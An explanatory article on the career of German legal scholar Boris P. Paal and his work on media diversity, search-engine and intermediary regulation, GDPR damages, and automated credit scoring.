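# Boris P. Paal: career and work in media, data and AI law

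## Education, university posts and work outside the university

Boris P. Paal (born 1974) is a German legal scholar who works on the law of media, data and artificial intelligence. Since October 2023 he has been Professor of Law and Regulation of the Digital Transformation at the Technical University of Munich (TUM), a tenured full professorship in the Department of Governance, according to TUM's *Prof. Dr. Boris P. Paal, M.Jur. (Oxford)*. Before that he held chairs in Freiburg and Leipzig, and for about three years he also sat as a part-time judge in Hamburg. He still held the Munich chair in July 2026, when he gave it as his affiliation in *Reformimpulse für den EU-Regulierungsrahmen* (Paal, 2026), slides for the Munich chamber of commerce dated 14 July.

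Much of his writing is in legal commentaries, reference works that explain a statute article by article and that German courts and lawyers use a great deal. He has also written legal opinions (*Rechtsgutachten*), which are expert analyses of a legal question, usually commissioned by a client. His list of publications and talks, *Schriften- und Vortragsverzeichnis* (Paal, 2026), contains 57 commentary contributions, 117 journal articles and nine books as of 30 March 2026. Many of the commentary contributions are updates of the same sections for new editions.

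### The route to a chair

German lawyers take two state examinations, the first at the end of a university law degree and the second after about two years of practical training (the *Referendariat*) in courts, public authorities and law firms. Passing both qualifies them to work as judges or attorneys. A professorship also requires a doctorate and, traditionally, a habilitation, which consists of a second thesis and an examination. Scholars who complete the habilitation receive the *venia legendi*, a licence to teach in named subjects.

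Paal spent the year from October 1994 at the Leibniz Kolleg in Tübingen and began studying law in Konstanz in October 1995. *Prof. Dr. Boris Paal*, his official profile at TUM, also lists law studies in Tübingen, which looks like an error made in shortening his curriculum vitae. The fuller curriculum vitae at TUM and an older one from the University of Freiburg, *Prof. Dr. Boris Paal, M.Jur. (Oxford)*, both list the Tübingen year as *studium generale*, a year of general studies across subjects.

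At Konstanz he specialised in private international law, the rules that decide which country's law applies to a cross-border case, and passed the first state examination in June 1999. He then spent a year as research assistant to Werner F. Ebke, and later worked for Ebke's chair again, in two cities, until 2009. In 1999 he and Ebke published a note on the liability of auditors, the earliest item in Paal's list of publications.

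Paal received his doctorate in January 2001 with the top grade, *summa cum laude*. His thesis, *Rechnungslegung und DRSC* ("Accounting and the DRSC"), dealt with accounting rules and the Deutsches Rechnungslegungs Standards Committee, Germany's private accounting standards body. Nomos published it the same year at 301 pages. He continued to write about this subject, covering the provisions for a private accounting body in four successive editions of a large commentary on the German Commercial Code from 2008 to 2024. He wrote his contributions to the first two editions with Ebke.

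Paal received his doctorate midway through a year abroad. From October 2000 to August 2001 he studied at Magdalen College, Oxford, where he earned the Magister Juris (M.Jur.) in European and comparative law with distinction. The M.Jur. is a one-year graduate degree that the University of Freiburg treats as equivalent to an LL.M., and it is the source of the suffix he uses after his name.

He began his traineeship at the Higher Regional Court of Düsseldorf in October 2001 and passed the second state examination in November 2003. During the first months of the traineeship he also worked as a junior lawyer at Hölters & Elsing, a Düsseldorf firm that is now part of Orrick, researching company and antitrust law. The firm helped pay to print his thesis.

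In January 2004 he returned to Ebke's chair in Konstanz, and that October he took up a post at Ebke's chair in Heidelberg, where he stayed until March 2009. The eleven journal articles he published between 2005 and 2008 cover subjects including auditors, supervisory boards, inheritance, consumer credit and cross-border contracts, but not the media. His first media law article, on broadcasting and other media rights in sports events, came out in 2009.

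By then he had already changed direction with his habilitation thesis, which is about how competition law affects media diversity. Heidelberg awarded the habilitation in January 2009, with a *venia legendi* (licence to teach) for civil law, commercial law, business law, private international law and media law. Freiburg gives the thesis title as *Meinungsvielfalt und Wettbewerbsrecht* ("Diversity of Opinion and Competition Law"), but Mohr Siebeck published the book in 2010 as *Medienvielfalt und Wettbewerbsrecht* ("Media Diversity and Competition Law"). For his examination lecture, he chose to speak about how to fill gaps in the UN convention on the international sale of goods.

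### Freiburg, Leipzig and Munich

Paal gave his trial lecture for the Freiburg chair in December 2008, a month before he finished his habilitation. He taught media and information law at Freiburg as interim professor from April 2009 and became full professor that November, at about 35. The University of Freiburg describes the chair as one for private and business law, media and information law, while TUM lists it as civil law, media law and internet law. He also directed the civil law department of Freiburg's Institute for Media and Information Law.

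During his twelve years in Freiburg, Paal was the faculty's dean of studies, responsible for teaching, from October 2012 to November 2014, and its dean from October 2016 to September 2018. In these years he also wrote several pieces on legal clinics, in which students give legal advice as part of their training. In October 2016 he and a Freiburg student group hosted a symposium of the national association of such clinics.

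In April 2021 he moved to Leipzig as full professor of civil and media law, information and data law, and became director of the university's Institute for Media Law, Data Law and Digitalization. He stayed until September 2023.

TUM has neither a law department nor a law degree, but it recruited Paal to what it calls a lighthouse professorship. In TUM's *NewIn* (2025), a short portrait, he described the move as a deliberate choice. He wanted to work internationally and across disciplines, learn about technologies while they are still new, and take part in change as early as possible. He criticises lawyers who wait until a product is finished and then explain why it cannot go ahead; he would rather be "an enabler and shaper". In practice, this means joining technical projects at the start so that legal questions influence the design.

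He also told TUM that when large language models came to public attention, he was surprised at how few answers legal scholars had, even to such basic questions as which data a developer may lawfully use for training. This is a fair argument for working closely with engineers. Some law students come to his lectures from LMU, Munich's other large university, but most of the people attending study computer science, engineering or political science. One drawback is that he has fewer law students from whom to recruit doctoral candidates, although he still supervises doctorates and at least one habilitation is under way at his chair.

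Part of the job at TUM is to carry research into practice. Paal works with ministries in "sandboxes", trial settings for drafting laws, teaches professionals at the TUM Institute for LifeLong Learning, and advises start-ups through the university's Legal Tech Colab. He is also active in the TUM Think Tank, a forum where researchers meet judges, policy makers and companies. His events there include a workshop on the future of data protection in June 2025 and a "data law day" in April 2026. In March 2025 he helped to bring the ACM Symposium on Computer Science and Law to Munich, as co-chair for local arrangements. (His own list has the symposium in 2005, an evident misprint.)

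### Judge, counsel and expert

Paal was a judge at the Landgericht Hamburg, a court of first instance for larger civil cases. His English profiles variously call it the "District Court" or the "Regional Court". He sat in a chamber for copyright and IT law and kept his professorship throughout, first in Freiburg and then in Leipzig. The University of Freiburg gives his start date as January 2020 and TUM gives it as February 2020, which may be when he began to hear cases. He left the court in 2023, the year he moved to Munich.

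Paal told TUM that working as a judge gave him a sense of procedure. Scholars mostly ask what the law permits, requires or forbids, while judges must also work out how to put the answer into effect in a lawsuit, where the parties have to plead and prove their case. Hamburg was a good place to learn this in his field because its court was among the first in Germany to set up a chamber for IT law.

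Paal has also worked for law firms as "of counsel", a lawyer who advises a firm without being a partner. He held this role at Nikol & Goetz from 2021 to 2024. In 2022 and 2023 he wrote eight journal articles with Dominik Nikol or Matthias Götz, whose surnames match the firm's, on topics including whistleblowing, external data protection officers and data transfers within corporate groups.

Sources differ on which firm Paal has belonged to since 2024. TUM names Aitava, while *Boris Paal*, a speaker profile from the university's centre for entrepreneurship, UnternehmerTUM, places him at Baumgartner Baumann, a small firm for data and digital regulation. He most likely moved from Aitava to Baumgartner Baumann, though the date is uncertain, and the curriculum vitae has not yet been updated. He gave a webinar for Aitava in January 2025 and one for Baumgartner Baumann in November 2025. At the start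 of 2026 he published an article on the EU's Data Act with Ulrich Baumgartner, and in February he ran a conference in Munich with Baumgartner Baumann. Joint events do not prove that he holds a post there, since he had already organised a workshop with the firm in October 2024, before his webinar for Aitava.

These posts matter to readers of his scholarship because they give Paal a view of much of data protection law from the side of those who have to comply with it. A firm that specialises in data regulation advises companies on the same statutes he interprets. The more than 200 talks he lists include sessions for Airbus, Beiersdorf, the Federation of German Industries and, in October 2025, a Meta event in San Francisco. He has also spoken to data protection officers, judges and a state data protection authority. Practice of this kind is common among German professors of business law, and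 none of this shows that a client shaped an argument.

Some of Paal's practical work aims to settle disputes out of court. UnternehmerTUM lists him as a certified business mediator. He is also connected to the IT conciliation board (*Schlichtungsstelle IT*) of the German Association for Law and Informatics (DGRI), although his formal role there is unclear. The website of his chair at TUM has an entry for the board, and in 2025 he published an article about it with Tristan Radtke and Charlotte Schick, two researchers at the chair.

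Profiles by UnternehmerTUM and the IAPP, an international association of privacy professionals, describe Paal as an expert to the European Commission, the Bundestag, the Alexander von Humboldt Foundation, the Leibniz Institute for Media Research and EUMETSAT, the European operator of weather satellites. Their wording is nearly identical, so they are probably based on one text he wrote himself and do not independently confirm each other.

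A parliamentary document records Paal's work for the Bundestag. Lars Castellucci, deputy chair of its interior committee, invited him to a public hearing on 24 June 2024 about a government bill to amend the Federal Data Protection Act. Paal accepted and submitted a four-page written statement dated 19 June, *Stellungnahme für die öffentliche Anhörung des Deutschen Bundestages* (Paal, 2024). Only the profiles mention his role for the Commission, and they give no date, subject or committee. It could be anything from a seat on an expert group to the occasional review of a funding application.

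Three of Paal's commissioned legal opinions date from 2018. He wrote one for the media authority of North Rhine-Westphalia on intermediaries, the search engines and social networks that select and rank other people's content. He wrote the other two with Moritz Hennemann. One, for the big data research project ABIDA, dealt with data in competition law. The other, for the Konrad Adenauer Foundation, dealt with the German statute that obliged social networks to remove illegal posts.

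### Journals, book series and doctoral students

Paal has co-edited the *Zeitschrift für Digitalisierung und Recht* (ZfDR), a journal on digitalisation and law, since 2020 and was also its managing editor until 2024. He joined the editors of the *Global Privacy Law Review* in 2020 and those of the *Zeitschrift für Wettbewerbsrecht* (ZWeR), a competition law journal, in 2024. He also co-edits two commentaries. One, with Hubertus Gersdorf, covers information and media law and has appeared online since October 2013 and in print since 2014. The other, with Daniel Pauly, covers the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) and reached its fourth edition in 2026.

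His longest-running editorial project is a book series at Nomos, which began in 2011 and had reached volume 86 by March 2026. According to the University of Freiburg's *Publication Series*, it is meant for studies that span private and public law and for readers in practice, politics and universities. The name of the series has changed along with his career. Volume 60, from 2021, belongs to the "Writings on Media and Information Law", while TUM's page *Dr. Tristan Radtke, LL.M. (NYU)* lists volume 84, from 2026, under the "Writings on Data, Information and Media Law". Three of the volumes are by Paal, one of them with Radtke.

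The series mostly publishes dissertations, very often by Paal's own students. By March 2026 he had supervised 54 completed doctorates, a large number for about sixteen years as a professor, and 47 of the theses had appeared in the series. The early theses deal with review sites, search engines and copyright on the internet, and the recent ones mostly with data protection and AI.

Radtke is one of the 54. He took his doctorate in 2021 with a prize-winning thesis on joint responsibility under the GDPR, studied at New York University, and is now writing a habilitation in civil law at Paal's chair. Hennemann, the first name on the list, has had the most prominent public career. He wrote on copyright enforcement and the internet in 2011, later became a regular co-author of Paal's, and took office as Germany's federal commissioner for data protection and freedom of information on 1 October 2026.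 He previously held a Freiburg chair in civil law with information, media and internet law, much the same fields that Paal had taught there. *Neuer Datenschutzbeauftragter* (beck-aktuell, 2026) reports that Hennemann promised early advice to the bodies he supervises at his first press conference, and said that a regulator should explain above all what is possible and how, not only what is forbidden. Paal had described his own role to TUM in very similar terms the year before.

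## Media diversity, search engines and platform power

Paal came to media law through competition law, the rules against cartels, abuse of market power and harmful mergers. In his habilitation thesis, published as *Medienvielfalt und Wettbewerbsrecht* (Paal, 2010), he asked how far these rules can secure a diversity of opinions and media, which he regards as a basic condition of free speech in a democracy. If competition law keeps many media companies in business, the public will probably hear more voices, though a healthy market does not guarantee a varied debate. German lawyers sum up the link between more companies and more voices as *Vielfalt durch Vielzahl*, or diversity through large numbers.

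### Competition law and diversity of opinion

When the publisher Axel Springer tried to buy the television group ProSiebenSat.1 in 2005, two authorities reviewed the deal with different aims. Springer owned *Bild*, Germany's best-selling newspaper, and ProSiebenSat.1 was one of the country's two large private television groups. The Federal Cartel Office examined the advertising and newspaper markets and found that the deal would strengthen dominant positions. The KEK, a commission that monitors concentration in private television, examined influence on public opinion. The group's channels had about 22 percent of viewers, below the thresholds in broadcasting law, but the KEK converted the reach of *Bild* and Springer's other media into equivalent viewer shares and calculated a combined share of more than 42 percent.

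The Cartel Office and the KEK both objected in January 2006, and Springer abandoned the merger. The Federal Court of Justice upheld the Cartel Office's prohibition in 2010, but the Federal Administrative Court held in 2014 that the KEK had acted unlawfully. So a merger can harm competition without meeting the legal test for too much power over opinion. A merger can also meet that test without reducing competition in any market, for example when a newspaper and a television channel that sell to different customers come under one owner.

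Paal argues that competition law can protect diversity only indirectly. He restated his reasons in *Intermediäre* (Paal, 2018), a legal opinion on search engines and social networks that refers back to the thesis. Competition law contains no test that refers directly to diversity. It relies on supply and demand to correct markets, but people do not acquire opinions in exchange for another good, so the "market" of opinions has no comparable mechanism. If the state tried to correct audiences' choices, it would also conflict with consumer sovereignty, the principle that customers decide for themselves what they want. Even when a wide range of media is available, people may not use it, because they are free to ignore whatever does not suit them.

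Paal still finds competition law useful, because economic power is fairly easy to measure and a good indicator of influence over opinion, and because keeping markets open remains worthwhile. For television, the special rules on media concentration cover part of what competition law cannot. He sees the two as separate bodies of law that apply side by side and sometimes conflict.

Rupprecht Podszun, a competition law scholar, is more optimistic. He argues in *Digitalisierung, Medienvielfalt und die Rolle des allgemeinen Wirtschaftsrechts* that competition law offers effective tools for dealing with media issues, and that giving it a stronger role would be an opportunity for open markets, particularly because general economic law sets hurdles for regulation. A Munich case lends this some support. In February 2021 a regional court there stopped Google from giving prominent boxes in its search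 results to articles from the Federal Health Ministry's website. The court relied on the ban on anticompetitive agreements, but it counted a threatened loss of media diversity among the arrangement's drawbacks. However, the case depended on an agreement between Google and the ministry, and on a competing health portal that was losing visibility and went to court. Competition law is much less useful when a ranking narrows public debate without harming anyone's business.

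The European Media Freedom Act of 2024 requires member states to assess how media mergers affect pluralism and editorial independence, separately from any review under competition law.

Paal covers both fields in the commentary on information and media law that he edits with Hubertus Gersdorf. According to his list of publications, he writes the sections on German and European competition law. The coverage of abuse of market power under German law grew from five printed pages in the first edition (2014) to 25 in the second (2021). He also covered the liability of internet services for other people's content until May 2024, when a new statute replaced the one he was explaining.

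### Search engines

Search engines made Paal's question about media diversity harder because they strongly influence what people read without being media companies in the usual sense. They also tend towards monopoly because, as Paal explains, more queries allow a search engine to improve its algorithm, and better results attract more users. In 2018 he put Google's share of search queries at well over 90 percent.

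Paal had addressed the subject in 2012 in *Suchmaschinen, Marktmacht und Meinungsbildung* ("Search Engines, Market Power and the Formation of Opinion"), a 92-page book. At the time, some critics were calling for "search neutrality", meaning an objective or natural order of results. Paal rejects this idea in the 2018 opinion, where he refers back to the book. He argues that no ranking can be fully objective, and that nobody should want one that is, since a ranking algorithm exists to put some results above others. Choosing the criteria always involves a value judgement, so in his view the useful legal question is which criteria and which interventions by the operator the law should allow.

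This standard is more workable than neutrality, but it leaves the difficult decisions to whoever lists the acceptable criteria. A search engine that puts its own shopping service first because users click on it can claim to be ranking by relevance. Someone then has to decide whether users click on the service because it is good or just because it is at the top.

In May 2012 Paal gave a talk with the same title as the book at an event in Berlin held by ICOMP, an industry group, and he spoke there again in March 2013 about protecting intellectual property online. Nothing in the public record reviewed here links ICOMP to the book. Paal names no client for it in his list, although he does name the bodies behind his commissioned opinions of 2018. His work on search engines had other audiences in those years, including Austrian hotel owners, who wanted to know how Google sorts their offers, and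 the law firm Gleiss Lutz.

### The 2018 legal opinion on intermediaries

The media authority of North Rhine-Westphalia, which supervises private broadcasting in the state, commissioned Paal to examine the place of intermediaries in the law on media diversity. He had already spoken there about the subject in January 2017. He had to determine whether the influence of search engines, social networks and video sites over what people see needed legal limits, and whether existing law already provided them. He signed the 43-page opinion on 14 February 2018, declaring that he had prepared it independently and impartially.

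Paal begins with the shift from scarce transmission capacity, which traditional broadcasting law dealt with, to scarce attention online. People can take in only a small part of the almost unlimited content available, so power lies with whoever selects, ranks and presents it. Ranking by popularity can make popular pages even more popular by moving them up the results. Personalisation can narrow what people see to topics and views they already like. Operators could also deliberately promote or bury opinions, often without users noticing. Because intermediaries live on advertising, they want the largest possible reach, which does not necessarily encourage varied debate.

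Paal cites better evidence on how much people use intermediaries than on how this affects their opinions. In a 2016 survey by the market research firm Kantar TNS, about 57 percent of German internet users, or more than 23 million people, got information through at least one intermediary every day. The Hans Bredow Institute, a media research centre in Hamburg, found the same year that traditional media and personal conversation still played a decisive part in forming opinions, even though intermediaries had become part of people's routines. Researchers in Mainz concluded in 2017 that Facebook was a relevant factor in forming opinions and more than a technical platform. As Paal reports them, none of these studies measured a narrowing of views. He still argues for acting as a precaution, citing the Federal Constitutional Court's repeated warnings that once something has gone wrong in the media,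 it is very hard to reverse.

#### Gaps in the law

Paal then reviews the existing rules and finds that none fits. In competition law, the most promising tool is the essential facilities doctrine, which can force a dominant company to share something that others need to compete, such as a port or a network. It applies only if a refusal could eliminate all competition from the company seeking access, the refusal has no objective justification, and no actual or potential substitute exists. It also generally covers only companies at different levels of a supply chain. Paal thinks the courts might adapt the doctrine to digital markets, but he does not base his proposal on it.

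In 2018, Germany's rules on media concentration were part of the Interstate Broadcasting Treaty, an agreement among the German states, which are responsible for media law. The rules were based on the number of television viewers, and their remedies, such as selling shareholdings, setting up programme councils and giving airtime to independent producers, would have achieved little with a search engine. The treaty also had rules for "platforms", meaning cable operators and sellers of pay-TV packages, which choose the channels for a limited number of places. An intermediary such as a search engine usually works in an open system, where the content is available anyway, and influences what people find. The Telemedia Act required online services to label advertising but not to explain their rankings.

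#### The remedies he weighs

One option was to write media diversity into the competition statute. A joint commission of the federal and state governments raised this in an interim report in December 2015 but dropped the passage from its final report in June 2016. Paal opposes such a rule. The federal parliament legislates on the abuse of economic power and the states legislate on the media, so it is unclear who could pass it. The rule would also put partly conflicting aims into one statute and could bring German competition law into conflict with EU law.

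The commission preferred to extend the rules on media concentration by treating control over people's attention as a new kind of power over opinion. Paal thinks this would keep a model built for television and miss the main problem, which is how intermediaries select content before anyone consumes it. Authorities would also have to measure each intermediary's influence on its users and weigh it against the influence of other media. The KEK's trouble with *Bild* suggests he is right to worry about this.

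He recommends a separate set of rules in the broadcasting treaty, modelled on those for platforms. It would cover any online service that presents users with content relevant to forming opinions "on the basis of selection decisions" (*aufgrund von Auswahlentscheidungen*). It would exclude blogs and messaging services that merely let people communicate. He leaves "algorithm" out of the definition so that the definition will not become outdated. Intermediaries would not need a licence, and their duties would increase with the number of people they reach. He prefers reach to turnover because turnover, though easier to measure, has less to do with influence over opinion.

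The core of the proposal is a ban on discrimination. An intermediary could treat content differently for a good reason, such as a technical requirement or relevance to the user, but better placement in return for payment would usually count as discrimination. Intermediaries would have to name the criteria by which they sort content, perhaps explain them, and label their own content. Paal rules out a general duty to disclose the algorithms themselves, because operators have a constitutionally protected interest in keeping trade secrets. He would supplement these rules with voluntary codes of conduct and complaints bodies. He also discusses whether intermediaries should have to favour especially valuable content, such as public broadcasting, but does not recommend it. Such a duty could interfere with the intermediaries' freedoms, and someone would have to decide what counts as valuable.

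Paal's proposal is moderate. He accepts that intermediaries probably have media freedoms of their own, and he warns that excessive rules could stifle innovation. The larger weakness is that his proposal addresses only some of the problems he identifies. A ban on discrimination helps a publisher whose articles a search engine has pushed down without good reason. It does little about popularity effects or personalised feeds, because it still allows platforms to favour content that is relevant to the user, so a feed could treat every publisher fairly and still show each user only one side of an argument.

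### The Interstate Media Treaty

The German states replaced the broadcasting treaty with the Interstate Media Treaty (*Medienstaatsvertrag*), which took effect in November 2020. It has separate rules for media intermediaries, as Paal had recommended, and its concentration rules still focus on television. Just, Birrer and He (2022) discuss these two sets of rules separately in their review of German law. Many people took part in the debate, so the treaty's similarity to Paal's recommendation does not show that the states were following his opinion.

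| | Paal's proposal of 2018 | Interstate Media Treaty |
|---|---|---|
| Services covered | Services that select and present any content relevant to forming opinions | Services that select and present content including other providers' journalism |
| Size | Duties increase with reach | Exemption below an average of one million users a month in Germany |
| Discrimination | Different treatment of content needs an objective reason | No unfair obstruction or systematic, unjustified unequal treatment of journalism whose visibility the service strongly influences |
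| Transparency | Name the sorting criteria and label own content | Publish the main criteria and their weighting, and explain in plain language how the algorithms work |
| Algorithms | No general duty to disclose them | No duty to publish the code, but media authorities can demand documents |

The treaty lets regulators demand documents, which fills a gap in Paal's proposal. Without some access to internal information, a regulator would find it hard to prove that a ranking discriminates. But the treaty protects less content than he wanted. Its ban on discrimination does not cover a private individual's political video that is not journalism, even though such a video may shape opinions.

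Enforcement is narrower too, because normally only a provider of journalism that has suffered discrimination can complain, and the media authorities may act on their own initiative only in obvious cases. The ban therefore works rather like competition law, since it protects suppliers against a powerful gatekeeper and relies on them to come forward. Users who think their feed has become one-sided have no claim under it. Publishers that depend on Google or Facebook for readers may also hesitate to complain about them. Paal examined the new rules in a 2020 journal article.

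### Data, social networks and section 19a

Paal wrote two other legal opinions in 2018, both with Moritz Hennemann, on related problems. The longer one, at 101 pages, concerns data in competition law. A search engine or social network may charge its users nothing and still do business with them, because they usually give their personal data in return, as Paal writes in his opinion for the media authority. In 2017, German lawmakers clarified that a market can exist even where a service is free.

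The other opinion, 14 pages long, reviews the Network Enforcement Act and makes recommendations. The act required large social networks to remove clearly illegal posts within 24 hours of a complaint, with fines of up to 50 million euros for systematic failures. Critics feared that networks would delete lawful posts to be safe. The EU's Digital Services Act has since replaced most of the Network Enforcement Act.

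Competition law moved closer to Paal's concerns in January 2021, when section 19a of the German Competition Act came into force. Under this section, the Federal Cartel Office first establishes that a company has "paramount significance for competition across markets". It can then prohibit specific practices, such as favouring the company's own services, without proving dominance in each market concerned. By the end of 2024, the office had made this finding for Alphabet, Meta, Amazon, Apple and Microsoft.

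In 2018 Paal argued that the law should treat an intermediary's services as a whole, because email, calendars, maps and search support each other and make remaining competition less likely. The first step of section 19a follows much the same logic. He and Tristan Radtke published a 40-page article on that step in 2026. Section 19a is still a competition rule. It can stop Google from favouring its own services over a rival's, but it does not address whether users see a range of opinions.

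### The country-of-origin principle

EU law determines whether German diversity rules can bind the largest intermediaries. Under the E-Commerce Directive of 2000, an online service is subject mainly to regulation by the member state where it is based. In matters within the directive's "coordinated field", other member states may restrict it only under narrow conditions. Google and Meta have their European headquarters in Ireland.

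In his 2018 opinion, Paal argued that the principle does not prevent Germany from applying media diversity rules to foreign companies, as long as the rules serve only diversity, do not discriminate and are proportionate. The EU has no power to legislate on media diversity for its own sake, so in his view such rules lie outside the coordinated field. He pointed out that the Court of Justice of the EU has long accepted media diversity as a reason for limiting the free movement of services, although it has also rejected Dutch restrictions on television advertising because they went too far.

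The directive partly supports him because it does not affect measures to defend pluralism, provided they respect EU law. But its coordinated field is broad and includes requirements on a provider's behaviour and the content of its service. A duty to explain rankings looks like such a requirement, whatever its purpose. When Germany notified the draft media treaty in 2020, the European Commission raised doubts about its compatibility with the directive.

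Two later developments have made his position harder to defend. In November 2023 the Court of Justice ruled on a challenge by Google, Meta and TikTok to an Austrian law on online platforms. It held that a member state cannot use the directive's exceptions to impose general rules on a whole category of services based elsewhere in the EU. Germany is therefore more dependent on Paal's argument that diversity rules fall outside the coordinated field. The European Media Freedom Act then showed that the EU can legislate on media pluralism by using its power over the internal market. Paal had not ruled out this indirect route in 2018, but he wrote that no such legislation appeared to be planned.

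He returned to the question in 2026 with an article on the country-of-origin principle and the limits of EU powers, which also discusses recent administrative court rulings. If the courts decide that the principle applies, Germany could enforce its transparency and discrimination rules against intermediaries based in Germany but would have great difficulty enforcing them against Google and Meta, which prompted much of the debate.

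## Data protection: commentary, damages, automated decisions and reform

The GDPR, which has applied since May 2018, allows organisations to process personal data only on one of six legal grounds, including consent, a contract, and a "legitimate interest" that is not outweighed by the interests of the person concerned. People can ask to see, correct or delete their data, and independent authorities can impose fines. Paal began explaining the regulation two years before it applied, and in 2026 he proposed rewriting several of its central provisions.

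### The Paal/Pauly commentary

Paal and Daniel Pauly, a lawyer in private practice, published the first edition of their commentary in 2016, the year the EU adopted the GDPR. New editions followed in 2018, 2021 and 2026. Since the second edition, the book has also covered the Federal Data Protection Act, the German statute that supplements the GDPR. The main text of the third edition ran to about 1,470 pages.

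In the third edition, Paal and Pauly divided the GDPR among a small group of authors. Paal wrote on most of the rights of people whose data an organisation holds (Articles 12 to 20), including access, deletion and the right to take data to another provider. He also covered the limits of these rights, data protection officers, codes of conduct and certification. He and Moritz Hennemann co-wrote the commentary on the duties to inform people. According to Paal's list of publications, his GDPR chapters, including the joint ones, grew from 168 pages in 2016 to 192 in 2018 and 244 in 2021. The chapters on rights grew from 83 pages to 125.

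In the Paal/Pauly commentary, Mario Martini wrote on automated decisions (Article 22) and Eike Frenzel on damages (Article 82), the two provisions Paal writes about most in his journal articles. A court that cites "Paal/Pauly" on either subject is therefore relying on Martini or Frenzel.

The first edition drew six reviews and the second three. The reviewers included both Thilo Weichert, a former data protection commissioner of Schleswig-Holstein, and Tim Wybitul, who defends companies in data protection cases.

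### Compensation for lost control

Article 82 gives a right to compensation to anyone who has suffered "material or non-material damage" because of an infringement of the GDPR. Financial loss causes few problems, but it is harder to decide whether to compensate someone whose phone number leaks onto the internet if nothing further happens to them. German law traditionally grants money only for serious injuries to personality rights, and many German courts at first dismissed small GDPR claims on similar grounds.

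Paal published seven journal articles on damages under Article 82 of the GDPR between 2020 and 2025, two of them with Claudio Aliprandi, who wrote a thesis on that provision. The articles cover the conditions for a claim, the early case law, the amount of damages, data scraping and loss of control, in roughly the order these questions reached the higher courts. In 2022 he and Ina Kritzer wrote about pursuing GDPR claims as a business model.

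#### The EU Court of Justice

The Court of Justice first ruled on the subject on 4 May 2023. The Austrian postal service had used an algorithm to estimate people's political leanings, and one man was upset to learn that it had linked him with a far-right party. The Court held that a claimant must prove damage and a causal link as well as an infringement, but that the damage need not reach any threshold of seriousness. Zoppel points out in *Aktuelle Rsp zum Schadenersatz bei Datenschutzverletzungen* that the Court also gave Article 82 no punitive function, so a company's bad conduct does not raise the award.

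In December 2023, in a case about a hacking attack on the Bulgarian tax agency, the Court held that fear of future misuse can itself be damage if the national court finds the fear well founded. Zoppel reads the judgment as already treating loss of control as damage, which goes a little beyond the Court's formal answer. But a month later the Court held that a purely hypothetical risk of misuse does not justify compensation. In that case, a shop employee had handed a customer's documents to the wrong person, who returned them within about half an hour, apparently without reading them.

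After these rulings, national courts differed on whether loss of control counts as damage, according to *Neues vom EuGH zum DSGVO-Schadensersatz*, an overview by the law firm CMS. On 4 October 2024, in a case about personal data published online by a Bulgarian commercial register, the Court accepted that even a temporary loss of control can be enough. The claimant must still show actual damage, however slight.

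#### The Facebook scraping judgment

Germany's Federal Court of Justice applied this case law on 18 November 2024. Between 2018 and 2019, unknown people had fed random phone numbers into Facebook's contact import tool, which matched them to user profiles. In 2021 the data of about 533 million users, some six million of them in Germany, appeared online. The claimant sought at least 1,000 euros in damages. A court in Bonn had awarded 250 euros, but the appeal court in Cologne had awarded nothing.

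The Federal Court held that the loss of control is itself damage, so a claimant does not have to prove misuse or even particular anxiety. The judges suggested that about 100 euros might be appropriate for the loss alone. As one guide, they mentioned the cost of regaining control, for instance by changing the phone number. They sent the case back to Cologne to decide the rest.

One objection to the judgment is that it almost removes the requirement of damage, since nearly every leak involves some loss of control. In its favour, nobody can call leaked data back, and victims can rarely trace later misuse well enough to prove it in court. The low figure is a compromise between these views. It gives an individual little reason to sue, but if all six million German users had claimed 100 euros each, Meta would have owed 600 million euros. The economics therefore favour law firms and consumer associations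 that bundle claims.

Paal (2026) discusses one part of this litigation in *Reformimpulse für den EU-Regulierungsrahmen zur Stärkung von Wettbewerb und Innovation*, the full study behind his July slides for the Munich chamber of commerce. Some people demand access to their data in order to prepare a lawsuit or obtain trade secrets. In March 2026 the Court of Justice allowed companies to refuse some abusive requests as "excessive", but Paal considers abuse too hard to prove because applicants do not have to give reasons. He would presume a request to be excessive if it is demonstrably coordinated, purely motivated by litigation or aimed at trade secrets, though the applicant could rebut this. He would also expect applicants to state their purpose.

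This would undo a ruling of October 2023, in which the Court of Justice let a patient obtain a free copy of his dental records without giving reasons. He wanted the records to prepare a claim against his dentist. Paal regards a duty to give reasons as a matter of proportionality. But such a duty would give companies a new ground for refusal, and many people ask for their data because they suspect that something has gone wrong and cannot yet prove it.

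### Credit scores and the right to a human decision

Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" that has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The exceptions are decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on the person's explicit consent. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can demand that a human review the case.

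#### The SCHUFA case

SCHUFA, Germany's best-known credit bureau, calculates scores for how likely a person is to repay a debt and sells them to banks and other businesses. After a lender turned down a woman's loan application, she asked SCHUFA what data it held on her and how it had calculated her score. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined the method, but kept the weighting of the factors secret. The data protection commissioner of Hesse declined to intervene, so she sued in the administrative court in Wiesbaden, which referred the case to the Court of Justice.

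SCHUFA argued that it only supplies information and that the bank decides. On this view, Article 22 can apply only to the bank. The borrower may then ask the bank to explain the logic behind an automated refusal, but the bank does not know the formula, and SCHUFA, which does, would owe no such explanation because it had decided nothing. If a bank employee formally signs the refusal, there may be no fully automated decision, even though the score determined the outcome.

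On 7 December 2023 the Court closed this gap by holding that calculating a score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into a contract. SCHUFA responded that most of its customers treat the score as important but rarely as the only deciding factor. The new test depends on how lenders use the score, which an outsider can hardly check.

Paal published a 28-page article on the case in 2023, while it was pending, and returned to it in a 2024 article that also covered damages for passing on data about contracts that customers were honouring. Also in 2024, the journal *Privacy in Germany* printed a debate between him and Schild, most likely Hans-Hermann Schild, a former presiding judge at the Wiesbaden court. Its title asks whether the Court had declared the SCHUFA score unlawful. The Court did not do so. A score that largely determines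 the lender's decision must fall under one of the three exceptions, and the obvious candidate was the scoring section of the Federal Data Protection Act. The Court had serious doubts that this section was compatible with EU law but left the decision to the Wiesbaden judges.

The government then proposed a new section on scoring in the bill on which Paal gave evidence to the Bundestag in June 2024. Parliament did not pass the bill before the February 2025 election.

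Paal's list of publications names no client for his articles on scoring or damages, but it gives such details only for separately published opinions and for printing subsidies. The omission is therefore weak evidence that the articles had no client.

#### His proposal for Article 22

In the 2026 study, Paal argues that the scope of Article 22 is still unsettled, especially the meaning of "similarly significant" effects. He proposes a new paragraph that would narrow the article's scope. A decision would have legal effects only if it decisively determines a person's legal status, contractual rights or something comparable. An effect would be similarly significant only if it is lasting and could lead to systematic exclusion, considerable economic harm or the loss of essential services.

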